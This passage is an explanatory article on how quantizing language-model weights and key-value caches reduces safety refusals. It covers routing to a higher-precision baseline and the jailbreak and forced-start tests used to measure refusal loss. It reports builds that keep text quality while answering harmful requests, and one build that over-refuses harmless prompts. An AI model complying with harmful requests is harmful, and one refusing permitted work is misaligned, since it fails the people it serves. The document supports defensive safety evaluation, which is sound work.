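# Routing quantized language models to a safe baseline: deciding once per configuration or on every request

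## Quantized models, safe baselines and the two kinds of router

Quantization stores the numbers in a trained neural network with fewer bits than its developer used. A quantized language model needs less memory and usually generates text faster, so most chat models that people run on phones and laptops are quantized, and operators on tight budgets serve quantized models to customers too. A quantized copy does not always behave like the original. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found copies that kept their text-quality scores but refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals.

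An operator who wants the savings without that loss can keep a higher-precision version of the model available and use a router, a rule that sends work to one version or the other. The operator can apply the rule once, when choosing what to deploy, or to every user request.

A build is one quantized copy of a model, made with a particular method and number of bits. A configuration is a model and the quantization format the operator serves it in, such as Llama 3.1 8B in a 4-bit format. The safe baseline is the higher-precision version of the same model. The operator compares the build with the baseline and uses the baseline instead when the build isn't good enough.

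### Rounding a model's weights

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Developers usually publish them as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in FP16 or BF16 format. Weight quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number, which a program can multiply by a shared number, the scale, to recover roughly the original value.

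For example, four neighbouring weights might be 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04. Four bits can represent sixteen whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. Dividing the weights by a scale of 0.1 and rounding gives 7, −3, 1 and 0. The file stores these integers and the scale, and at run time the program multiplies each integer by the scale to get 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.00, which are close to the original weights. With two bits, the whole numbers run only from −2 to 1, so the scale must rise to 0.7 to reach the largest weight, and the other three round to zero.

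*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the general rule for quantizing a weight *w* with a scale *s*. The stored integer is *q* = round(*w*/*s*), clipped to the available range, and the recovered weight is *s* × *q*. Some formats also store an offset for groups of weights that are not centred on zero. Under the usual approximation, each extra bit cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter.

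The scales also take up space, so engineers quote bits per weight as an average over the whole file. In the simplest 4-bit format that Kurt describes, each block of 32 weights shares one scale. If that scale takes 16 bits, the block needs 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

Many of the format names come from llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, and from GGUF, its file format. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the digit is the nominal number of bits. The K marks a newer family of formats that groups weights into blocks of 256 with several scales inside each, and the last letter (S, M or L) marks a small, medium or large variant. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize*, the tool that makes these files, lists measurements for Llama 3.1 8B:

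| Format | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) | Prompt tokens read per second | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16.00 | 14.96 | 923 | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 865 | 51 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 | 759 | 67 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 822 | 72 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 | 752 | 70 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 | 784 | 80 |

Q2_K uses more than three bits per weight, partly because of its scales and partly because llama.cpp leaves some parts of the model at higher precision. Two files labeled Q4_K_M can also hold different roundings of the same model, because llama.cpp can quantize with an optional importance matrix, a set of statistics about which weights matter most.

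AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) and GPTQ are methods for choosing the rounded values, and operators mostly use them at 4 bits. Both first run sample text through the model, and *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they work. AWQ finds the input channels that carry large values, rescales the weights on those channels before rounding to reduce the error, and reverses the rescaling on the input side. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence, compensating at each step for the error it has already introduced.

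FP8 quantization is milder. It keeps floating-point numbers but uses eight bits for each, and it often covers activations (the values that pass between layers) as well as weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an FP8 version made by rounding each weight to the nearest FP8 number, with one fixed scale per output channel. The server computes new activation scales for every token (a word or word fragment that the model reads or writes).

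An operator can also quantize the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has already processed. This is a server setting and does not change the weights. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues tested it in vLLM, a widely used serving program, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*. Moving the cache from 16 bits to FP8 halves its size, and in their best cases it cut the delay that each cached token adds to a generation step to 54% of the 16-bit level. A full description of a deployment therefore includes the precision of both the cache and the weights.

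The safe baseline is usually the FP16 or BF16 release. Kadadekar used the highest precision available when there was no FP16 version to compare against. Some models have no 16-bit original available. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in 4-bit form, and the "full size" file on Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* page averages 4.55 bits per weight.

A "safe" baseline is only relatively safe. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the 16-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to talk a model out of refusing. Routing to a baseline like that restores the original model's behaviour, including its failures.

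### Refusal and how to count it

A model refuses a prompt when it declines to do what the user asked. Its refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts that it refuses. The refusal loss is the safe baseline's refusal rate minus the build's, in percentage points. If the baseline refuses 90 prompts in 100 and the build refuses 70, the refusal loss is 20 points.

The count depends on who or what labels the replies. One method is keyword matching, in which a script searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". It takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it counts a refusal in unusual words as compliance, and it counts a reply that opens with an apology and then complies as a refusal. Kaya found replies of the second kind. Kaya also ran tests that forced the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Keyword matching was useless in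 those tests because the forced words filled the part of the reply that the script checks.

The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that receives the request and the reply and returns a label. Kaya's judge labelled each reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent, and the forced-reply test counted the first two as harmful. Kadadekar used both methods and flagged any configuration where the two refusal rates differed by 20 points or more.

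Judges also make mistakes. When Kadadekar had a second, stronger model relabel 11,470 items, its labels matched the first model's on 89.9% of them. This shows that the two models apply the labelling scheme similarly, but a person might apply it differently. Kaya labelled replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced each one, and compared those labels with a judge's. Agreement was 78%, 81% and 90% on three models. On the first of these, Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of the forced-start replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3% harmful. Much of the gap came from replies that hit a 128-token limit just as they began to comply. A refusal loss therefore means little unless the tester has labelled the baseline and the build in the same way, with the same length limit.

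Refusing more is not always better, because a model can also refuse harmless requests. Testers need a separate set of harmless prompts to detect this.

### How a server produces a reply

A server answers a request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel, fills the key-value cache and produces the first token of the reply. During decode, also called token generation, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each based on the prompt and the reply tokens before it.

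Prefill does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it loads, so processor speed limits it. Memory speed limits generation, which has to fetch all the model's weights from memory for each token, as *SiFAR* (2026) explains. This accounts for the two speed columns in the llama.cpp table. Going from F16 to Q4_K_M cuts the data to fetch by more than two thirds, and generation rises from 29 to 72 tokens per second, while prompt reading slows slightly. On that machine, a request sent to the baseline instead of the build would be no slower in prefill but would take about 34 milliseconds per generated token instead of 14. The gain also depends on the chip. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardware without low-precision arithmetic converts the weights back to 16 or 32 bits as it runs, which leaves only the benefit of the smaller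 memory footprint.

Because fetching the weights is the slow part, servers batch many users' requests together. Each step loads the weights once and, as *DeltaServe* (2026) describes it, emits one token for every active request. Larger batches produce more text per second in total but make each user wait a little longer. A build and its baseline have different weights, so their requests cannot share a batch.

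Two measures describe the delay that a user feels. Time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first piece of the reply. It includes time in the queue as well as prefill, and on a busy server the queue can be the larger part. Time per output token is the average gap between pieces after that. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a work in progress submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines it as

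time per output token = (total time − time to first token) / (number of output tokens − 1).

If the first token takes half a second and each later token takes 50 milliseconds, a 201-token reply takes 0.5 + 200 × 0.05 = 10.5 seconds. Fifty milliseconds per token is about 900 English words a minute, which is faster than most people read.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives typical production targets of 0.5 to 2 seconds to the first token for chat, under 0.2 seconds for coding and voice, and 50 to 100 milliseconds per token. Benchmarks can be stricter about the time per token. In the interactive test of the model GPT-OSS 120B run by MLCommons (2026), the industry body behind the MLPerf speed tests, 99% of requests must get their first token within 2 seconds and take no more than 15 milliseconds per token. A 100-millisecond safety check before the reply begins would use 5% to 20% of the time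 a chat service has to produce its first token, and at least half of the time a voice assistant has.

### One request through each router

Suppose that a user asks for an email that imitates a bank and tells the recipient to confirm a password.

With a configuration-level router, the operator has already decided which model will answer before this user arrives. In Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 163*, which simulates such a router, the operator keeps a registry of configurations, each with a score from a small sample of harmful prompts. The report's score is the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a build's refusal wording has drifted from the baseline's. At deployment, the operator compares the score with a threshold and either approves the build or replaces it with the safe baseline for all its traffic. When the request for the bank email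 comes in, the server passes it to whichever version is running. Nothing inspects the text, so the router adds no step to the reply. If the operator has approved a build that complies with this prompt, the user gets the email.

A per-request router requires both the quantized model and the safe baseline to be available while the service runs. It also requires a scorer, which is a classifier, judge model or other program that rates a single request or reply. When the rating crosses a threshold, the safe baseline answers instead of the quantized model. The scorer can run at different times, and its timing determines which delay increases.

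A per-request router that runs before generation sees only the prompt. It may send a request to the baseline based on the words "imitate a bank" alone. The check increases the time to first token for every user, including someone asking how to grow roses.

A scorer that runs during generation scores the reply as the build generates it. If the reply turns into a usable phishing email after thirty tokens, the server can stop and start again on the baseline, which has to process the prompt from scratch. The user may already have seen the opening lines of the first reply.

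The last option is to score the finished reply. This gives the scorer the most information, but the server must withhold the text until the check is done. Gaikwad notes that without streaming, the time to first token equals the total time, so in the example above the first word would appear after 10.5 seconds plus the time the check takes, instead of half a second.

A score that works for one router may not work for the other. RTSI compares a sample of replies with the baseline's, and Chimeraforge states that nobody has shown that RTSI works on a single reply.

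Most routers in commercial use pick a model by cost or difficulty, sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large, expensive one, and their designers judge them by answer quality per unit of money. The two routers described here choose between versions of one model, and the test is whether the build still refuses what the baseline refused. A difficulty router does not protect against lost refusals and could make the problem worse. A phishing email is easy to write, so a request for one would tend to go to the cheapest model available.

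An operator choosing between the two safety routers needs to know how much testing each requires before deployment, and how much memory and upkeep afterwards. The operator also needs to know how much delay each adds, and whether that delay affects every user or only those whose requests go to the baseline. The hardest question is what each router misses, because a configuration-level router can't catch a bad reply from a build it has approved, and a per-request router catches only what its scorer flags.

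## How quantization changes refusal

In all three 2026 studies described here that tested models quantized to 8 bits per weight, those models refused harmful requests about as often as their originals. At around 4 bits, the drop in refusal rate ranged from nothing to almost 70 points, and a few builds refused more often than their originals. An operator can't tell which builds refuse less often by looking at the number of bits or the quality of the text.

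### Builds that keep their quality and lose refusals

Kadadekar ran the same tests on 51 configurations of six small models: Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Forty used GGUF formats, from 16-bit down to Q2_K, and eleven used 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) describes these configurations in more detail and gives refusal rates on 220 harmful prompts, about half of them jailbreaks.

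Kadadekar also scored the quality of each configuration's text, mainly with BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference text by meaning rather than exact wording. Kadadekar calls a configuration hidden-danger if quality falls by no more than 2 points while refusal falls by at least 10, and near-hidden-danger if quality falls by between 2 and 5 points.

Nine configurations met the hidden-danger definition, and one nearly did. Seven of the nine were among the set's eleven AWQ or GPTQ builds, and the other two were among its 34 GGUF builds. The table shows eight of the ten, with the quality changes Kadadekar reported and the refusal losses Banterhearts measured by keyword matching and with a judge model.

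| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Refusal loss by keywords (points) | Refusal loss by judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | 61.8 | 37.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | 55.5 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
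| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | 12.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

The remaining two are Mistral 7B in AWQ and GPTQ, which lost 15.9 and 12.3 points by keywords.

Llama 3.2 1B quantized with GPTQ is the worst case. Its refusal rate, measured by keyword matching, fell from 93.6% to 25.5%, while its BERTScore rose. An operator who tested only quality would have approved it, and might have preferred it to the original. Banterhearts attributes the higher BERTScore to full answers to harmful requests scoring better than one-line refusals. That explanation works only if the scored replies include answers to prompts that the original model refused.

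The four AWQ and GPTQ builds outside the hidden-danger group, all Qwen2.5 models, also had their refusal rates, as measured by keywords, fall by 14 to 48 points. Their quality fell too, by at least 13 BERTScore points for the 1.5B model, so a quality check would have caught them.

For each model, Kadadekar correlated every quality score with every safety score across that model's builds. Each of the 36 pairings was positive for some models and negative for others. The correlation between BERTScore and refusal, for example, was positive for three models and negative for three. Each correlation rests on only a handful of builds, so the individual values mean little, but an operator can't take a quality threshold that works as a rough guide to safety for one model and apply it to another.

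Measurements of the model's internals also did little to identify which builds had stopped refusing. Earlier research had found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in a model's internal activations. Kadadekar found that quantization left this direction almost unchanged in every build, including the ones that no longer refused. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true whether or not the build still refused.

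*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) gives a milder example of the same problem in medical models. It tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at 16 bits and in 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ, measuring accuracy on medical exam questions and refusal on 450 harmful medical requests. Qwen2.5 7B was among the models whose accuracy held up best at 4 bits. Its accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.9% on one exam and from 29.7% to 29.2% on another, but its refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%.

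Twagirayezu and Mitra report Qwen's refusal loss as 17.8% because they divide the change by the starting rate. In percentage points the loss is 6.6, below the 10-point threshold for hidden danger. Meditron-7B's 28.3% loss is only 2.9 points, from 10.2% to 7.3%. If the two runs of 450 prompts each are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for Qwen's loss is about 0.4 to 12.8 points. The study also counted refusals by keywords. It supports the claim that quantization can change accuracy and refusal by different amounts, but it is weak evidence of how large the difference is.

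The five original models had refusal rates from 10.2% to 74.9%, and they differed from one another much more than any of them differed from its 4-bit build.

### How much of the loss comes from the counting

The keyword and judge columns in the table disagree most on the GGUF builds. All three lost more than 10 points by keywords, but none did by the judge. Banterhearts reports a larger disagreement for a build outside the table. Llama 3.2 1B in Q2_K refused 36.8% of prompts by keywords and 97.7% by the judge, compared with 93.6% and 100% for the original. The refusal loss is therefore about 57 points by keywords and about 2 by the judge.

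Keyword matching and judges both have trouble identifying refusals from a badly damaged model. Quantization can change the wording of refusals, which keyword matching then misses, while a judge may count garbled text as a refusal because it contains nothing harmful. The operator needs to read some of the replies to find out which has happened.

Keyword counts are close to useless for Mistral 7B. The keyword script counted 23.6% of the baseline's responses as refusals and the judge counted 91.3%, because Mistral's refusals use wording that the script does not match. A 12-point drop in the model's keyword refusal rate could therefore mean that it refuses less or that it words its refusals differently.

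The judge figures are also less reliable because Banterhearts changed judges between rounds of data collection. Qwen2.5 7B appears to have labelled the Llama baselines, while Gemma 3 12B labelled the Llama AWQ and GPTQ builds. If Qwen was the more lenient judge, part of the Llama loss comes from the switch. The Phi-2 comparison used Gemma for both the baseline and the quantized versions and still shows a loss of 28 points.

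Kadadekar's second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with Gemma on 91.1% of the plain refusal items, and all ten configurations stayed in the same categories under its labels. Where the two judges differed, Sonnet was usually stricter, especially on replies that surround harmful content with disclaimers. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one particular judge, but it doesn't resolve the difference between judge and keyword results.

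The large refusal losses on AWQ and GPTQ builds remain despite all of this, but the GGUF cases are doubtful. For example, an operator who sets a 10-point limit on refusal loss would replace Llama 3.2 1B in Q3_K_S under keyword counting but approve it under the judge.

### Why bits per weight is a poor guide

Banterhearts concludes that the quantization format affects refusal more than the number of bits per weight. Judged by keywords, Llama 3.2 1B refused 90.5% of prompts in Q4_K_M, which uses nearly 5 bits, and 80.0% in Q3_K_S, which uses about 3.5. It refused only 31.8% in AWQ and 25.5% in GPTQ, even though both use 4 bits, which is between the other two. Banterhearts advises against AWQ and GPTQ in any safety-critical use.

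That advice goes further than the evidence supports. The GGUF builds and the 16-bit baselines ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library. A difference between the two programs, such as how they wrap a prompt, would look like an effect of the format. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers as well would separate the effect of the program from that of the format. Banterhearts also made only one AWQ and one GPTQ build per model, with default settings, except that Phi-2 has no AWQ build because the conversion failed.

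The pattern is more orderly within GGUF. Kadadekar found no hidden-danger configurations in Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M or Q4_K_M, and the refusal rates measured by the judge changed by at most 2.7 points in those formats. Because one Q4_K_M build failed on another safety measure, Kadadekar still treats Q5_K_M as the lowest format worth considering, and only after a review of each model.

### Labels that change while the rate stays put

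Before asking whether 4-bit quantization changes refusal, a tester needs to know how much the labels change when nothing important is different. Kaya measured this on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, using an 8-bit build of each model as the control. These builds predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals.

Running the original twice with the same settings gave identical replies, but on 562 harmful requests in the forced-start test, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit builds' replies matched the original's word for word. Label churn, the share of prompts whose label from the judge differs between two versions in either direction, was 9.6% for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B.

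The overall share of harmful replies barely changed, by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, and all three intervals include zero. Roughly as many prompts switched from safe to harmful as from harmful to safe. According to Kaya, many of these replies sit close to the border between refusing and complying, so a tiny change in the weights alters an early word, and the rest of the reply follows from that word.

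A prompt-by-prompt comparison of a quantized build with its original will therefore show changed answers even when the build is fine. With churn of 3% to 10%, between 17 and 57 of 562 prompts get changed answers. A few striking examples of a quantized model answering prompts the original refused are not evidence of a refusal loss.

Most deployed models also generate text partly at random, which adds churn. When Kaya turned on random sampling, two runs of the same 16-bit model differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B.

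### Two 4-bit builds that moved in opposite directions

At 4 bits, churn in the forced-start test roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. Kaya used a paired test to check whether labels changed more often in one direction than the other. The test counts only the prompts on which the two versions got different labels.

For Qwen2.5-3B, 101 of the 562 prompts changed label between the original and the 4-bit build. On 68 of them only the 4-bit build gave a harmful reply, and on 33 only the original did. Chance alone would rarely produce a split that uneven. The net change of 35 prompts raised the rate of harmful replies by 6.2 points, from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya's own reading of a sample of replies gave a rise of 19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33, so the increase is well supported but its size is uncertain.

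Llama-3.2-3B did not shift in that test, but it became less compliant on 400 jailbreak prompts where the model began the reply itself. The original fulfilled 45.0% of the requests and the 4-bit build fulfilled 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test. It had seemed to comply 10 points more often on a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, but on the 400 new ones the rise was 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

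The Llama build should not be called safer, because it also refused harmless requests more often when they were written in the style of jailbreaks. Kaya tested 210 such requests, and the refusal rate rose from 9.5% for the original model to 15.2% for the build. The two behaved alike on plainly worded safe requests, so the build had become more sensitive to the style of writing. A router that checks only for lost refusals would approve this build, and some users would have legitimate requests refused.

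### The matched-perturbation test

The same quantization pushes Qwen towards compliance and Llama towards refusal. Refusal may be so sensitive that any disturbance of a certain size would have these effects, or the particular pattern of rounding errors may matter. To test these explanations, Kaya disturbed the weights by the same amount in other patterns.

The four weights from the earlier example, 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and −0.04, show how it works. Their 4-bit rounding errors are 0, +0.01, −0.02 and +0.04. Kaya built three kinds of altered model from errors like these:

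- The mirror subtracts each error instead of adding it, which gives 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and −0.08.
- A shuffled version keeps the same errors but assigns them to different weights. One shuffle gives 0.74, −0.31, 0.13 and −0.06.
- A random version replaces the errors with noise of the same overall size.

If the models simply tended to shift in one direction, all of these should shift a model the same way real quantization does. Kaya also scaled the real quantization error to half and twice its size. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in points, on the test where each model had shifted.

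| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror of the error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled and random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Shuffled and random versions of the rounding error produce estimated shifts that average close to zero. Reversing the error reverses the estimated shift, and enlarging the error makes the shift larger. The shift's direction therefore comes from the specific rounding error, not from a general weakness in the model.

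The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled versions shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, an average of nearly half the real effect, so some of its extra caution may not depend on which weight got which error. Neither mirror result is significant on its own. Six random draws per model is also a small sample, though the steady change with the size of the error is hard to explain any other way.

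The Llama version in the half-error row predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, so it would probably pass a standard check of text prediction, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was 5.8 percentage points lower. Conversely, MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, damaged text prediction more than any other working build that Kaya tested, but it did not change Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour.

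### The same label on different files

The effect of quantization depends on the specific error it introduces, so two files with the same model name and format can behave differently. Kaya tested several formats against the original models. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not the one in Llama. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, although it changed the labels on 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts. Kaya compared Q4_K_M with a 16-bit version running in the same program, which avoids the problem in the Banterhearts data.

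Llama 3.2 3B appears in both studies. In Kadadekar's matrix, the refusal rate fell 22.7 points for its AWQ build and 20.9 points for its GPTQ build. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the AWQ build did not shift significantly, and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often than the original model. The studies used different prompts, conversion tools and settings. For example, Kadadekar's builds use one scale for every 128 weights, while Kaya's use one for every 64. Nobody has run both sets of files through the same test, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes to the difference in results.

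A configuration-level router's registry should identify the exact file, for example by a checksum, and store a score for that file. An entry labeled only "Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ" could cover both a build that has lost a fifth of its refusals and another that refuses more than the original. The same problem arises when a supplier replaces a file with a new conversion under the old name.

Kaya advises using 8-bit builds where memory allows. No 8-bit build in the study shifted significantly after correction. At 4 bits, nothing Kaya measured predicted which builds would shift, so each 4-bit build needs a comparison with its original model.

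### Quantizing the key-value cache

Quantizing the key-value cache can reduce a model's refusals even when the weights stay at 16 bits. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven models, from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, at several cache precisions. They mostly simulated low precision by rounding the cached values and converting them straight back, then confirmed the main pattern on one model with real low-precision storage.

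Their main measure is the conditional flip:

conditional flip = (prompts the original refused and the quantized version answered) / (prompts the original refused).

This measure counts only prompts that move from refusal to compliance. Prompts that move the other way do not reduce it, so ordinary label churn always makes it positive.

Xu and colleagues present Mistral-7B as the leading case of a silent failure, because a 4-bit cache flipped 15.2% of its refusals while hardly changing its text prediction. The original model refused 328 of 520 harmful prompts. With the 4-bit cache, it complied with 50 of those but refused about 44 others that it had previously answered. The refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 61.9%, a refusal loss of 1.2 points, so by Kaya's standard the change is mostly churn. Those 50 prompts did get answers that the original would have withheld, but the refusal loss gives no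 reason for a configuration-level router to reject the setting.

Other models had real losses. The table adds perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, where lower is better.

| Model | Cache bits | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache | Refusal rate, quantized cache | Conditional flip | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 99.0% | 10.0% | 90.3% | 6.5 → 44,985 |
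| Mistral-7B | 4 | 63.1% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 5.2 → 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 93.8% | 47.7% | 51.6% | 6.9 → 62 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 91.9% | 74.6% | 20.1% | 5.3 → 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 93.1% | 96.3% | 1.7% | 6.4 → 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.8% | 7.7 → 11.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 99.0% | 8.1% | 91.8% | 7.7 → 2,589 |

The bit width at which refusal collapses depends on the model. Xu and colleagues place it at 6 bits for Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 for Mistral-7B, 3 for DeepSeek-7B, and 2 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The change can be abrupt, as with Gemma, which went from almost no flips at 3 bits to 91.8% at 2. Size helps up to a point. Unlike the 7B version, Qwen-2.5-72B still refused normally at 3 bits, but it collapsed at 2.

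The largest losses of refusal were easy to detect. A perplexity of 44,985 means that the model has stopped producing sensible text, and any quality check would catch it. With its 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B also refused 97.2% of a set of safe prompts, up from 4.8%. An operator might more easily overlook the loss in Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits, where refusal fell by 17 points and perplexity rose only modestly. Llama-3.1-8B predicted text much worse but refused slightly more.

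Xu and colleagues also ran twelve scripted conversations in which a harmful request followed one or more friendly turns. With a 4-bit cache, 75% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals flipped, and none of Mistral-7B's did. Twelve scenarios on two models are too few to establish a rate, and Qwen was already failing on single prompts at that setting. In a separate test, padding the prompt with up to 8,192 tokens of unrelated text did not make the flips steadily worse.

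### Diagnosing and repairing the cache

According to the cache study, an operator can give each cache channel its own scale instead of accepting a setting as it is or falling back to the baseline. The cache at each layer has many channels, and a few usually hold much larger values than the rest. If all the channels share one scale, the small values round to almost nothing, like the small weights in the earlier 2-bit example. Separate scales avoid this.

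The diagnostic of Xu and colleagues measures whether separate scales would save the refusals. The tester quantizes one layer's cache at a time to find the layer that causes the most flips. At that layer, the tester compares the flip rate under one shared scale with the rate under a scale for each channel:

Per-Channel Reduction = 1 − (flip rate with a scale per channel / flip rate with one shared scale).

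For Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer, the rates on 520 prompts were 22.3% and 6.7%, a reduction of 70%. When the reduction is large, giving each group of 64 channels its own scale will probably repair most of the damage. Otherwise, keeping the sensitive layers at 16 bits is probably the better option. The tester also counts how many layers cause flips, since repairing one layer does little when the damage is spread across thirty.

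The right repair can remove most of the flips. Quantizing in small groups cut Gemma-2-9B's flips at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7%. Keeping the first two layers of Qwen-2.5-7B at 16 bits cut its flips at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model, and the repairs add less than 1% to latency.

The headline numbers overstate how reliably the diagnostic identifies the right repair. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the reduction was 54.5% on a small set of calibration prompts. On the 520-prompt set, the flip rates were 21.4% and 82.9%, a reduction of 74%. The published decision table recommends small groups alone above 70%, but they barely helped this model, with 88.2% of its refusals still flipping. An operator can use the diagnostic to decide what to try, but should measure refusal again on the repaired version before approving it.

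### FP8 caches in a working server

Few operators would run a 2-bit cache, but FP8 is a common choice. Xu and colleagues tested an FP8 cache in vLLM with Qwen-2.5-7B and 100 harmful prompts. FP8 has two variants. Of the eight bits, e4m3 uses three for the digits of a number, while e5m2 uses two and has an extra bit to cover a wider range of sizes.

The model refused 99 of the 100 prompts with a 16-bit cache, 93 with an 8-bit floating-point cache in the e4m3 format, and 69 with one in the e5m2 format. In the simulated tests, an 8-bit integer cache flipped only 0.2% of this model's refusals, so "8-bit cache" is not a precise enough description to test against.

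Chimeraforge's Technical Report 163 cites FP8 cache tests that found no effect on safety. Both results can be correct. Of the eleven models Xu and colleagues tested, Qwen-2.5-7B has the most fragile cache and is the only one they ran with FP8 in vLLM. Most of the others lost almost nothing with a simulated 8-bit cache. The FP8 variant also matters, as the gap between 93 and 69 refusals shows. The number of prompts matters too, because a test that finds no flips among 100 refusals is still compatible with a true flip rate of nearly 4%.

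A null result therefore applies only to the model and FP8 variant that produced it. Operators of Qwen-2.5-7B cannot rely on a null result from another model, and Qwen's results are little reason to give up FP8 on Gemma. Switching a running service's cache from 16-bit to FP8 also creates an untested configuration, even though the model file is the same.

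## Scoring a configuration before it is deployed

An operator has to test each configuration against its safe baseline, because they can't tell from the number of bits or a quality score which builds have stopped refusing. The operator fixes the baseline and the serving settings, runs the same prompts through both versions, labels the replies, computes a score and records it. The score can measure how far the wording of refusals has drifted, as the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) does, or it can measure the drop in refusals directly, with a statistical test to separate that drop from chance.

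### Running the comparison

The baseline and the build should differ only in quantization, so the operator keeps everything else the same: the serving program and its version, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the maximum reply length, the precision of the key-value cache and the chat template (the text and markers the program wraps around a user's message). Templates can change without anyone editing them. Llama's inserts the current date, so Kaya pinned the date to keep runs comparable. For the llama.cpp builds, Kaya sent prompts as token IDs instead of text and compared the server's count of processed tokens with the number sent, to detect whether the program was adding or dropping any.

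Batch size also belongs on the list. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 138-143* uses the term "safety flip" for a prompt whose safety label changes with the number of requests the server processes together. If the operator tests the baseline one request at a time and the build in large batches, some label changes may come from the batching.

A quick check that the conversion worked can prevent a wasted safety test. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B was broken. On average, it gave each token of the original model's replies about 11,000 times less probability than the original did. A version with some layers at 6 bits was just as bad, and Kaya excluded both.

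The harmful prompts should include both plain requests and jailbreaks, because a build can lose refusals on one kind and gain them on the other. In Chimeraforge's Technical Report 163, Llama 3.2 3B in AWQ refused 15 more of 100 plain requests than its baseline did, as measured by keywords. On the full set of 220 prompts, it refused 50 fewer. The whole loss was in the jailbreaks, so a test with only plain requests would have shown an improvement.

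The operator also runs harmless prompts through both versions. Kaya used 250 plainly worded requests and the 210 written like jailbreaks. The results can count in a build's favour. For example, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on harmful prompts, but its refusal rate on the jailbreak-style harmless requests fell from 21.0% to 12.4%.

### Checking the labels by hand

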